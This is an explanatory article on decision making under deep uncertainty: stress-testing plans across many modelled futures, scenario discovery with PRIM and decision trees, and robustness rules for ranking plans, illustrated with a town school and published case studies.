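# Decision support under deep uncertainty: how scenario exploration tools work and why planners have been slow to use them

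## What deep uncertainty is and what the tools try to do

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for choosing what to do when nobody can reliably forecast future conditions. Analysts test a plan against many different futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They usually apply the methods to decisions with effects that last for decades, such as those about reservoirs, flood defences and airports. The methods grew out of work in the early 1990s, and many depend on computer models that analysts run hundreds or thousands of times.

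*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the policy research institution RAND, gives the standard definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes.

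In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Lempert and colleagues took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and defined it themselves. Their definition covers unknown odds, as Knight's did, and also disputes about models and values. Two councillors who agree on every probability still face deep uncertainty if they cannot agree how to weigh cheap water against leaving the river alone.

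*Deep uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) describes five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, people admit they are not quite certain but do not measure their uncertainty. At level 2 they can give probabilities, and at level 3 they can only rank futures from more to less likely. At level 4 they can list futures but cannot rank them, and at level 5 they know only that they do not know. Levels 4 and 5 count as deep uncertainty. Walker and colleagues match "cannot agree" to level 4 and "do not know" to level 5. This slightly oversimplifies, since their own account of level 4 includes people who cannot rank futures simply because they lack data.

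When Kwakkel defined deep uncertainty for general readers in *Managing deep uncertainty*, a commenter approaching it from ordinary risk management doubted that disagreement was enough to make uncertainty deep. People often start out disagreeing, the commenter wrote, but a sound process with a good facilitator often brings them to agreement. The commenter added that people can rarely list several futures without having some grounds for thinking one likelier than another. Kwakkel replied that many decisions mix deep and ordinary uncertainty, and that running a stable operation for the next few weeks involves little of the deep kind. The objection is a good reason to try discussion first, but Kwakkel gave an example that discussion would not resolve. Researchers have several methods for turning climate scenarios into local ones, and the choice of method can substantially change the final advice,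 but Kwakkel could see no meaningful probability to attach to that choice.

### Unknown values, disputed causes and unlisted variables

Suppose a town has to decide how large a new primary school to build, and the building will stand for fifty years.

Part of the planners' uncertainty is about numbers. They know roughly how enrolment depends on births and new housing, but not how many children local families will have twenty years from now or how many houses developers will build. They can write down a range for each number and try values across it.

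A dispute about causes is harder to handle. One official thinks families move for jobs and the school will fill as the houses do. Another thinks a good new school draws families, so a bigger school creates part of its own demand. If past records fit both accounts, averaging the two forecasts produces one that neither official believes. Analysts can still build both versions of the model and test the plan in each.

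Planners may also leave an important variable off their list entirely. If they drew up the list in 2015, for example, they might not have considered that a pandemic could let parents work from home and move to cheaper towns. They could not then have tried a range of values for that variable or built rival models of it. Such a variable looks obvious only once somebody names it. In a real case, most studies that forecast the Channel Tunnel's traffic left out two things that mattered, competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers.

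The unlisted variable is the hardest of these for every tool, because a computer can only vary what somebody has put into the model. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated their approach with a model of global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. It left out education, so no run could show what better schooling might do. They argued that a sufficiently diverse set of futures will most likely contain one close enough to what happens, but that depends on the model including the right variables. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, had already complained that modellers represent in detail whatever they can model well and ignore the rest.

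Lempert and colleagues' remedy was to challenge a group of RAND experts, standing in for the real parties, to think of surprises that would defeat the plan they had arrived at. The plan, called Safety Valve, sets ten-year pollution targets and relaxes them if they prove too costly. The group's suggestions came down to three: a technological leap that doubles the rate at which economies cut pollution per unit of output, an epidemic that doubles death rates between 2030 and 2050, and a future generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing its ancestors valued. The analysts changed the model to include each one.

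Without surprises, Safety Valve did clearly worse than the best available plan in 51 of 2,278 futures. With the technological leap, it did so in 61 of 2,264. Without the leap, each of these bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future before a decision maker should switch to the best rival plan. With the leap, each would have to be about five times as likely. The paper calls this change marginal, though the threshold roughly halved. It also concedes that with more time, or more willingness to rework the model, its experts would undoubtedly have found surprises that did threaten the plan. The test therefore shows only that Safety Valve can withstand the surprises that one group of colleagues thought of.

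### Predict, then act

Planners traditionally forecast future conditions, choose the plan that does best under the forecast, and then vary a few assumptions to see whether the choice holds. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". A town using it to plan a school might forecast 420 pupils and build fourteen classrooms. The method works well where the past is a fair guide to the future, as it is for refuse collection or next month's post.

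The best plan for the forecast future may be a poor one for a slightly different future. Expert panels do not remove this problem. In 1964 two researchers used the Delphi method to describe the world of 2000. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. Seven of the eight specific projections failed, including mining on the Moon and control of regional weather. Lempert and colleagues add a political difficulty. Everyone can see which assumptions favour which plan, so each party picks the probabilities that suit it, and they end up arguing about the forecast instead of what to build.

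DMDU methods reverse the order. Analysts begin with a proposed plan, stress-test it to find what would make it fail, revise it, and test it again. Lempert compares the two approaches in a set of slides and credits the reversed one to a 2014 World Bank paper by Kalra and others. The town would start with the fourteen-classroom school and ask what would have to happen for it to stand half empty or to turn children away. If a housing slump could leave it half empty and a rush of young families could overfill it, the planners might build ten classrooms on a plot with room for six more. Both officials could accept that plan without settling their dispute about why families move.

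Walker and colleagues describe a debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a programme that compensates insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks. Analysts ran a model through several thousand futures, varying 17 assumptions about the attack, the spread of insurance beforehand and what Congress would pay afterwards. The existing programme was expected to cost taxpayers no more than any proposed alternative unless both attacks causing more than $40 billion in losses were much more likely than estimated at the time and later Congresses refused to compensate owners without insurance. Many policymakers thought that combination unlikely. Walker and colleagues, who include one of the method's developers, say only that the analysis "appeared to help" resolve the debate.

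This approach brings in probabilities late, once the analysis has narrowed the choice to a few plans. Analysts then ask how likely a plan's failure conditions would have to be before somebody should prefer another plan. Some climate researchers think that is too late to introduce probabilities. They argue that if experts decline to give them, people who know less will supply their own. Kwakkel's commenter worried that favoring robustness leads to timid plans. A government can, for example, make an economy very stable by driving it into stagnation. Kwakkel agreed that stability is worth nothing unless the results are also good.

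The extra work is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is deep, planners have real freedom to change the plan, and the system is too complicated for experts to trace an action to its results by intuition. A town with one affordable site and one standard school design, for example, would learn little from a thousand model runs.

### The four-part framing

Before testing anything, the parties have to agree on what to include in the analysis. Lempert and colleagues sort these inputs into four categories, abbreviated XLRM, and many later studies use this scheme or a similar one.

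| Letter | What it holds | The town's school | The 2003 sustainability study |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertain factors outside the planners' control | Births, house building | Economic growth, resilience of the environment |
| L | Levers: the actions available | Number of classrooms, spare land | Policies to cut pollution per unit of output, near-term targets |
| R | Relationships: the model that links actions and uncertain factors to results | How enrolment responds to housing and to the school itself | The equations of a simulation model called Wonderland |
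| M | Measures of success | Children without places, empty rooms, cost | Income per head, length of life, environmental quality |

A future is one choice of X and one choice of R, which together form a full set of assumptions for a single run of the model. A plan is a combination of levers (L). Under the definition of deep uncertainty, people may lack probabilities for X, dispute R, or disagree about M. Lempert and colleagues dealt with disagreement about M by scoring every plan on four measures, which gave different weights to rich and poor countries and to the environment. The table leaves out any variable that nobody lists, and the main chance to notice such a variable is when a varied group of people fills in the table.

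### Where the methods came from

The word "scenario" entered planning through Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who wrote imaginary accounts by people living in the future. Kahn reportedly picked up the term when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it in favour of "screenplay". In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he combined such storytelling with long runs of economic and population data, but still told only a single story. By then the oil company Shell had begun to work with small sets of contrasting stories. In one, from the late 1960s or soon after, oil prices rose very fast, and people in the field believe it gave Shell an advantage in the crisis of 1973. Lempert and colleagues give a similar account of the price collapse of the early 1980s, though this evidence all comes from one firm.

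They objected that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary and that scenario planning of this kind offers no systematic way to compare plans across them.

Steven Bankes came at the problem from computer modelling. His 1992 paper for the US Army includes a satirical tale in which the Joint Chiefs commission a combat simulation of several million lines of code. It grows until nobody can understand it, then collapses, and work on its successor starts at once. Bankes thought such failures stemmed from confusing two uses of models. Engineers can use a simulated wind tunnel to predict because they can check it against experiments, but nobody can stage a world war several times to check a model of one. A run of such a model shows only what would follow if its assumptions were right. Many runs with different assumptions can still support an argument for one policy over another, though the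 argument itself has to persuade. Bankes called this practice exploratory modelling, and RAND's better-known *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) drew the same distinction between the two uses.

The 2003 book joined the two lines of work, replacing a handful of stories with "hundreds to millions" of computer-generated cases. A research community formed around such methods a decade later. According to the DMDU Society's *annual meetings* page, the World Bank invited 40 people to Washington for the first gathering in November 2013. The Society came out of the second meeting, at RAND in 2014. About 100 scientists and practitioners attended the third, in Delft, according to *Report from the Third workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Haasnoot, Lawrence and colleagues, 2016).

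### The tools, and a puzzle about their use

Planners can choose from several kinds of tools. Analysts can run a model repeatedly to test a plan in many futures, then look for the conditions under which it fails. This search is called scenario discovery. Robustness comparison ranks rival plans by how well they do across many futures, using a stated rule that does not require agreed probabilities. Adaptive plans pair a first step with later steps that planners prepare in advance and take only if a monitored indicator reaches a set value. In scenario workshops and tabletop exercises, officials talk through an imagined future or event, often without any modelling. Planning support systems are software, usually map-based, that planners use to build and compare options themselves.

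The research literature on these tools is large, but their developers report limited use. The theme of the 2014 meeting was "Engaging Practitioners", and the DMDU Society's mission still includes the aim to "facilitate their use in practice". Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, listed a fuller evaluation of the method's impact and effectiveness among the work still to do, sixteen years after the book that introduced the method at length.

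It is odd that planners have been slow to use these tools, because the field's founders, Lempert and colleagues, defended robustness partly on the ground that many decision makers already reason that way when they cannot predict. If so, the tools should have suited planners. Perhaps experienced people do not reason that way, or using the software differs from what they do unaided. The tools may also suit individual planners well enough but cost too much, or conflict with what organisations demand of a plan. Or planners may have held back simply because nobody has shown them good evidence that the tools improve decisions.

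## Running a model many times to find where a plan fails

Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a stress-testing method, from the ideas in their 2003 book. Analysts choose the uncertain factors and a range for each, draw a sample of futures from those ranges, run the model for every plan in every future, and mark the runs in which a plan fails. They then look for simple conditions that most of the failures share, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. The US government has used the method in planning for the Colorado River. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still presents the method in much the same form, using a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies as the example.

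In scenario discovery, analysts look for the conditions shared by the runs in which a plan fails. People who write scenarios by hand usually cut a long list of uncertain factors down to a few "drivers" before working out the consequences. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that this loses interesting combinations of factors. In scenario discovery, analysts run the model with all the factors and shorten the list once they can see which ones made a difference.

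### Choosing and sampling the futures

Suppose the town's planners propose a school with fourteen classrooms and list three uncertain factors. Developers might build between 0 and 120 houses a year, births might be up to 30% above or below today's level, and mortgage rates might be between 2% and 7%. The planners should set these ranges wide, because no run will use values outside them.

Testing every combination on a grid can take too many runs. With ten values per factor, three factors take 1,000 runs and nine take a billion. Analysts therefore usually use Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 1,000 futures, a program divides each factor's range into 1,000 equal intervals, takes one value from each interval, and combines the values of the different factors at random. For five futures, it would split house building into five bands of 24 houses and use each band once, and do the same for births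 and mortgage rates. The sample covers the whole range of every factor, however many factors there are.

The sample of runs does not cover every combination of factors. If a plan fails only when three factors are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it will fail in about one future in 1,000, and an analyst could easily miss the failure. In *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) check their sample size with a rule of thumb. They take the *k*-th root of the number of runs, where *k* is the number of factors, to find how many values per factor a grid of the same size would have. The suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3, based on subjective comparison with other studies. Their 200 runs with three factors give 5.8. A widely used data set from Benjamin Bryant and Lempert has 882 runs and nine factors, which gives 2.1. An analyst would need eight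 million runs to reach 5.8 with nine factors.

Analysts can also throw out futures that conflict with the past. The model in the carbon tax study had thirty uncertain inputs, and the analysts kept only combinations that reproduced economic growth and energy market shares from 1950 to 2000. This left 1,611 futures, whose projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

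### Marking the failures

The model runs once for each plan in each future, so three plans and 1,000 futures take 3,000 runs. The analysts then decide what counts as failure. They can use a fixed standard, such as a quarter of the school's places being empty in its twentieth year, or they can count a plan as failing when it does much worse than the best available plan in the same future. Either way, the usual search treats each run as a pass or a failure, so under the fixed standard a school that is 24% empty passes and one that is 26% empty fails. Changing the threshold can change which conditions the search finds, so it makes sense to try more than one.

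If the fourteen-classroom plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 futures, that does not mean it has a 20% chance of failing, because the share of failures depends on the ranges the planners chose. If they had let house building range up to 240 houses a year, and the school had filled up in all the added futures, the share would have dropped to about 10% with no change in the town.

### Peeling away the successes

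Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) to look for conditions shared by the runs where the plan fails. The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published PRIM in 1999, and Bryant and Lempert described how to use it for scenario discovery in 2010.

PRIM treats each future as a point in a space with one axis for each factor, and starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5% or 10% of the futures still inside, off the top or bottom of each factor's range. With three factors, there are six possible slices. In its simplest version, the program removes whichever slice leaves the highest share of failures in the remaining box, then repeats the process on the smaller box.

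In the town's first round, each slice holds 50 futures. The 50 with the most house building contain no failures, so removing them would leave 200 failures among 950 futures, or 21.1%. The 50 with the most births contain two failures, and removing them would leave 20.8%. Removing the 50 with the least house building would also remove 30 failures, leaving 17.9%. The program therefore cuts off the futures with the most house building. After about 27 such cuts, 250 futures remain.

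The method is called "patient" because it cuts thin slices. A program that halved the box at every step would go from 1,000 futures to 250 in only two cuts, and a bad first cut would ruin the result. According to R-universe's software documentation, *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, peeling ends once the box holds too few futures or its average result drops below a set threshold. An optional "pasting" step adds slices back where the program has cut too far.

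The program keeps every box it passed through, from the largest to the smallest, and the analyst chooses one. Three measures guide the choice:

- **Coverage** is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of failures in all the futures.
- **Density** is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of futures inside it.
- **Interpretability** is how easily people can understand the box. Analysts usually approximate it by counting the factors that the box restricts and the number of boxes.

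Suppose the planners pick a box with three limits: fewer than 60 new houses a year, births below today's level, and mortgage rates above 2.2%. It holds 240 futures, including 156 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 78% and its density 65%. The mortgage limit rules out few futures, since rates in the sample start at 2%. When the planners drop it, the box grows to 250 futures with 160 failures, which raises coverage to 80% and lowers density to 64%. In return for the slightly lower density, they get a condition they can explain in one sentence: the school stands partly empty when building is slow and births have fallen.

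| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Under 60 houses a year, births below today's | 250 | 160 | 80% | 64% |
| Under 45 houses a year, births at least 6% below today's | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

Tightening the box removes 60 futures in which the plan works and 40 in which it fails. Planners who intend to cancel classrooms whenever the town enters the box would want the tighter one, because false alarms are expensive. The wider box would be better for finding most of the ways the school could end up empty, though it still misses 40 failures scattered among the 750 futures outside it.

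Bryant (2009) notes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that the three measures generally conflict and that no all-purpose formula combines them. The software therefore offers several boxes to choose from, as Lempert explains in slides published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020). In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used experiments and interviews to study whether decision makers can use the resulting scenarios.

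### The same search on real data

Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The plan failed if it cost too much, which it did in 89 of 882 futures. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free EMA Workbench software, repeats the search on their data. The chosen box contains 87 futures, 67 of which are failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 77%.

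Three of the box's four limits describe a recognisable situation in which cheap biomass is fairly scarce, biomass beyond the cheap supply costs more than $150 a ton, and people hardly cut their fuel use when prices rise. The fourth requires biofuel production to cost more than about $73 a unit, in a range that starts at $67. A significance test gives a probability of about 0.16 that a limit this useful would appear by chance, so the tutorial drops that limit. This adds eight futures to the box, one of them a failure, and leaves coverage at 76% and density at 72%. A second search among the remaining 21 failures found no box good enough to keep, so they are unexplained.

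Analysts can also check a limit by repeating the search on random resamples of the runs and counting how often the limit comes back. The limit on how people respond to fuel prices came back in all ten resamples, and the biofuel cost limit came back in nine, even though it had just failed the significance test. Slides for the DMDU Society's *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) report a similar check on the same nine factors. In that check, the limit on people's response to prices came back only half the time when the boxes had to reach the same coverage. The two checks may have started from different boxes, but an analyst who runs either must still judge which limits to believe.

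### Revising the plan

The town's box points towards the ten-classroom plan with spare land. The planners would run that plan through the same 1,000 futures. It might fail much less often when building is slow, but it might also produce new failures when families arrive faster than builders can add classrooms. The planners would then have to find a box that describes the new failures and decide which of the two problems they would rather have.

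In the carbon tax study, analysts made a similar comparison before scenario discovery algorithms were available. They tested doing nothing, a tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and a tax and subsidy together. The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and new technology faced few barriers to spreading. Otherwise, the combination did best. The analysts had looked closely at only a few of the thirty uncertain inputs to reach this conclusion, so they used a search program to vary the others and look for futures that contradicted it. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is a tougher test than asking colleagues to suggest surprises because a program can try far more combinations, but every combination still goes through the same model.

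### Decision trees and decision scaling

The main alternative to PRIM is the decision tree. The usual version, called CART, splits all the futures in two using the one factor and cutoff value that best separate failures from successes. It then splits each group the same way until every future is in a group that is either small or made up almost entirely of failures or of successes.

The tutorial also ran a tree on the renewable energy data and got eight boxes. The two densest boxes together contain 130 futures, including 74 of the 89 failures, which gives 83% coverage and 57% density. PRIM's single box had lower coverage and higher density. Both methods identify expensive extra biomass and people's weak response to fuel prices as causes of failure, but the tree never uses the supply of cheap biomass, which has strong statistical support in PRIM's box. An official deciding what to monitor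 would therefore get a different list from each method.

Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, tested the methods on shapes they had drawn themselves. They scattered 10,000 points over each shape, blurred its edges, and checked how well each method recovered it. One method was a newer kind of decision tree that can make slanted cuts, which ought to help because real boundaries often slope. In the town, for example, a few more houses can make up for a few fewer births, and a rectangular box fits that trade-off badly.

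| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | Ordinary tree | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Slanted tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | Ordinary tree | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Slanted tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. Its scores are hardly better, and on the rectangle the slanted tree slightly beats it on both measures. PRIM's advantage is simplicity. The slanted tree's single region for the barbell takes four inequalities, each mixing both factors, which would be hard to explain to most councillors. The comparison covers only two two-dimensional shapes, and the researchers picked PRIM's boxes by hand. The results support using PRIM more strongly when people have to discuss the output than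 when only a computer will read it.

Decision scaling, which water researchers developed, needs no search algorithm in its basic form. Analysts first ask the people who run a system what would count as failure. They then change a few climate conditions step by step and record which combinations make the system fail. For a reservoir, they might raise temperature by 0 to 5 degrees and vary rainfall from 30% below today's level to 30% above. The results fit on a chart with temperature on one axis and rainfall on the other, and a line separates the climates in which the reservoir supplies enough water from those in which it runs short. The analysts bring in climate projections only after this step, to see how many fall in the area where the reservoir runs short.

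Like RDM, decision scaling tests the plan before anyone debates likelihoods. Its chart is easier to read than a nine-dimensional box, and analysts can plot new projections on it without running the reservoir model again. However, the method works best when only two or three factors dominate. Counting projections is also an unreliable way to estimate probability, because climate models share code and assumptions, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models.

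### Street greenery and stress in Copenhagen

Torres Lahoz and colleagues used scenario discovery to ask when extra vegetation along four walking routes in Greater Copenhagen would fail to reduce stress. Their stress model came from Lisbon. Twenty adults aged 20 to 36 watched 72 street videos, each 21 seconds long, and rated how pleasant each one was and how alert they felt. Software measured the share of the picture taken up by buildings, people and vegetation. The researchers trained the model to predict stress from these shares and the viewers' personality scores. It accounted for 53% of the variation in stress.

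For Copenhagen, they fed the model street photographs from the public platform Mapillary. They varied the walker's extraversion and the shares of buildings and people in view, with each share ranging from half to one and a half times its current value. They ran 200 futures for each route and counted the plan as failing when predicted stress rose instead of falling. It failed in 19 of the 200 futures in Nørrebro, 28 in Nordhavn, 29 in Nørreport and 34 in Hellerup.

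The Nørrebro box contains the futures in which buildings fill more than 17.3% of the view and the walker's extraversion is above 3.80. It includes 17 of the 19 failures, a coverage of 89.5%. Only about 61 of the 200 futures have extraversion that high, so the box's density, the share of its futures that are failures, must be at least about 28%, compared with 9.5% for all 200. The extraversion limit is hard to act on because a city cannot choose its pedestrians' personalities. The Lisbon viewers averaged 3.12, so the box describes unusually outgoing walkers more than a possible future for the street. The limit on buildings is more useful because planners can monitor and control how densely a street is built up.

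The study demonstrates the procedure clearly, but it is weak evidence about trees because its results depend on a model of twenty people watching videos in Lisbon, and nobody tested whether that model holds for walkers in Copenhagen. The researchers warn that the small Lisbon sample may have hidden or distorted the effect of some features. They also had to adjust the data from the street photographs. Drivers take many of these photographs from the road, so they showed few people, and the researchers added ten percentage points to the share of people to compensate.

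They also tried to reduce the number of runs, which matters when each one takes hours. They began with 100 futures, fitted a fast statistical stand-in for the model, and used PRIM's box to choose 50 more futures to run. The stand-in then classified 192 of the original 200 futures correctly, but only 19 of the 200 were failures, so a rule that called every future a success would have been right 181 times.

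### Where the search goes wrong

Unlisted variables are also a problem for PRIM, as in the Copenhagen study. Torres Lahoz and colleagues mention that noise can cause poor mental health and that trees can reduce noise. But their model uses only pictures and personality scores, so none of their futures could include noise. If traffic noise makes greenery fail on busy streets, their search would miss the failure or attribute it to something visible, such as buildings.

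The edges of a box also look more exact than they are. In the renewable energy data, the limit on cheap biomass falls at 755.8 million tons, but that number depends on which futures were sampled. With 89 failures, a single failure moves coverage by more than a percentage point. Bryant listed the choice of sample, and its effect on how far to trust a scenario, among the theoretical problems still open in 2009. Extra runs near the edges make them sharper but don't correct a sampled range that was too narrow.

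Another weakness of PRIM is that it takes the best slice available at each step. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that it can therefore settle on a box that no small change would improve, even when a very different box would do better. They propose running the search many times on randomly altered versions of the data and combining the results. This helps when an unlucky sample has skewed the search. But when two boxes explain the failures about equally well, as with the biomass, planners are better off seeing both.

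Planners can tolerate all of these problems if they use a box to start a discussion. A wrong model is more serious, because a search can return a box with excellent coverage and density that describes only the model's mistakes. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists, in a table of energy modelling methods, the criticism that sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects a model's results, does not "truly" explore uncertainty about structure. The same criticism applies to RDM whenever analysts vary only the inputs of a single model.

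### Using several models

Defenders of the method reply that analysts don't have to use a single model. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, describe exploratory modelling as work with a set of models that fit the available data and knowledge, because the uncertainty prevents anyone from narrowing the set to one true model. Analysts can then repeat the exercise with the people affected, who can point out what is missing from the models.

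The planners could build a model for each of the two town officials' theories, one in which families follow jobs and one in which they follow good schools. They could then run 500 futures in each and treat the choice of model as another factor. The plan might fail 150 times in the jobs model and 50 times in the schools model.

PRIM can now remove a whole model in a single slice, and Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen show that this kind of either-or factor can distort the search. Removing the second model raises the share of failures from 20% to 30%, while removing the 50 futures with the most house building raises it only to 21.1%. The simplest rule picks the slice that raises the share most, so PRIM discards the second model at once, along with half the futures and a quarter of the failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested an alternative rule, already suggested by Friedman and Fisher, that divides the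 gain by the number of futures removed. Under that rule the house-building slice scores slightly higher, at 0.021 points per future against 0.020, and both models stay in for the next round. Ter Horst and colleagues report that analysts have adopted few of the proposed improvements to scenario discovery on any significant scale. The exception is a new rule for choosing slices, which spread because the most widely used software made it the default.

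Sometimes analysts can fit both theories into one model. The planners could add a factor for how strongly a good school attracts families, and setting it to zero would represent the first official's view. Similarly, four factors in the carbon tax study controlled how much obstacles such as users' slow learning from one another held back new technology. The same model could therefore represent an economy in which a carbon tax is nearly enough by itself and one in which it has to be combined with subsidies.

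This answers much of the objection. If the plan works in both officials' models, they don't have to settle their dispute to make this decision. If it fails in only one, they know the dispute matters, and they can look for evidence that would settle it, such as whether families moved into nearby towns before or after those towns opened new schools.

The reply works less well when one side's theory is hard to put into equations. A resident might say that families stay away because the town has a reputation for ignoring newcomers. Unless somebody turns that into a model, the computer will test the plan only against the officials' two theories. Rival models may also omit the same thing, particularly if the same consultants built both. Repeating the analysis with residents present makes it more likely that somebody will notice, provided the planners invite them early enough to change the model.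 In the Copenhagen study, 16 officials, academics, planners and people from non-profit groups met at a workshop in Lisbon. They helped choose the streets to film, but the researchers chose the uncertain factors later, drawing on their fitted model.

Even with several models and willing participants, the result may depend on which plan the analysts start with. They look for failures in that plan and then repair it, so a town that starts with fourteen classrooms may end up with a different school from one that starts with ten. Researchers do not yet know when repeated rounds will lead to the same answer from any starting point. Until they do, planners have good reason to start from at least two quite different plans.

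## Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

Stress-testing often leaves planners with several plans, each of which fails in some futures. If they agreed on probabilities, they could weight each plan's results by the probability of each future and choose the plan with the highest total. Without agreed probabilities, they need another rule for ranking the plans by their results across many futures. Researchers call such rules robustness metrics, and two of them can rank the same plans in opposite orders.

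### Four rules and one table

Let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the result of plan *x* in future *s*, where higher numbers are better, and let *n* be the number of futures. Let *b*(*s*) be the best result any plan achieves in future *s*, and let *c* be the minimum standard.

| Rule | Score for plan *x* | In symbols | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case (Wald) | Its lowest result in any future | min over *s* of *f*(*x*, *s*) | Highest |
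| Smallest maximum regret (Savage) | The furthest it ever falls behind the best plan | max over *s* of (*b*(*s*) − *f*(*x*, *s*)) | Lowest |
| Satisficing share | The share of futures in which it meets the standard | (number of *s* with *f*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *c*) / *n* | Highest |
| Average performance | Its mean result | (sum over *s* of *f*(*x*, *s*)) / *n* | Highest |

The first two rules are named after the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage, who published them around 1950. The satisficing share is based on Herbert Simon's observation that decision makers often look for an option that meets their requirements, even if a better one exists. The average gives every future equal weight, on the principle, usually credited to Laplace, that people should treat futures as equally likely if they have no reason to think otherwise.

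Suppose the town's council scores three plans on an agreed scale, on which the standard is 6. Plan A is the fourteen-classroom school. Plan B builds nothing and pays neighbouring towns to take the children, on terms that give the same modest result in every future. Plan C is the ten-classroom school with spare land.

| Plan | Building boom | New employer | Rising births | Housing slump | Worst | Largest regret | Share at 6 or above | Average |
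|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 75% | 6.75 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0% | 5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 25% | 6 |

The best results in the four futures are 12, 7, 7 and 5. Plan A matches the best result in the first three futures and falls 4 points short in the slump. Plan B falls 7 points short in the boom. Plan C is never the best plan but is always within 2 points of the best result. A comes first on the satisficing share and the average, B on the worst case, and C on regret, so councillors who accept every number in the table can still disagree about which school to build.

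Each rule leaves out some information about the plans. The worst-case rule leaves out plan A's lead over plan B in three of the four futures. The satisficing share, like the pass-or-fail marking in scenario discovery, does not measure how badly a plan misses the standard, and changing the standard can change the result. If the council lowers the standard from 6 to 5, plan B passes in all four futures and moves from last place to first.

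A plan's regret depends on which other plans are being compared. Suppose we add a plan D that scores 12 if the new employer comes and 1 in every other future. Hardly anybody would choose it, but it raises the best result in the new-employer future from 7 to 12. Plan C's largest regret rises to 7, while plan A's rises only to 5, so A now ranks above C. Critics of the rule object that an option nobody wants should not change the choice between the others.

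A council that finds the worst-case rule too pessimistic could use one proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst results. Plan B ranks first if the best result gets less than a sixth of the weight, plan C ranks first from there up to 60%, and plan A ranks first above that. The councillors would have to agree on the weight.

### Why rules disagree, and how often

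McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break each rule into three steps. The analyst first converts the results into another form, such as regrets or passes and failures, or leaves them as they are. The analyst then selects which futures to use, for example only the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the selected numbers into one score. Rules that carry out these steps in similar ways tend to rank plans similarly. Rules also tend to agree when one plan beats another in nearly every future, because the choice of futures then matters little.

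McPhail and colleagues tested this account on three cases. They compared 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply across 125 futures, and 19 plans for operating Italy's Lake Como across 28 futures. In the third case, they compared 11 flood-protection plans across 3,000 futures for the Waas, an invented river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta. They then checked whether two rules ranked each pair of plans in the same order.

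| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The average, the worst case and regret agree far more often here than in the town's table, except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, which means supply fell short of demand every year. The worst-case rule therefore gave those plans the same score, which made it little help in Adelaide, while the other rules separated them. Much of the disagreement there comes from these ties, not from opposite rankings.

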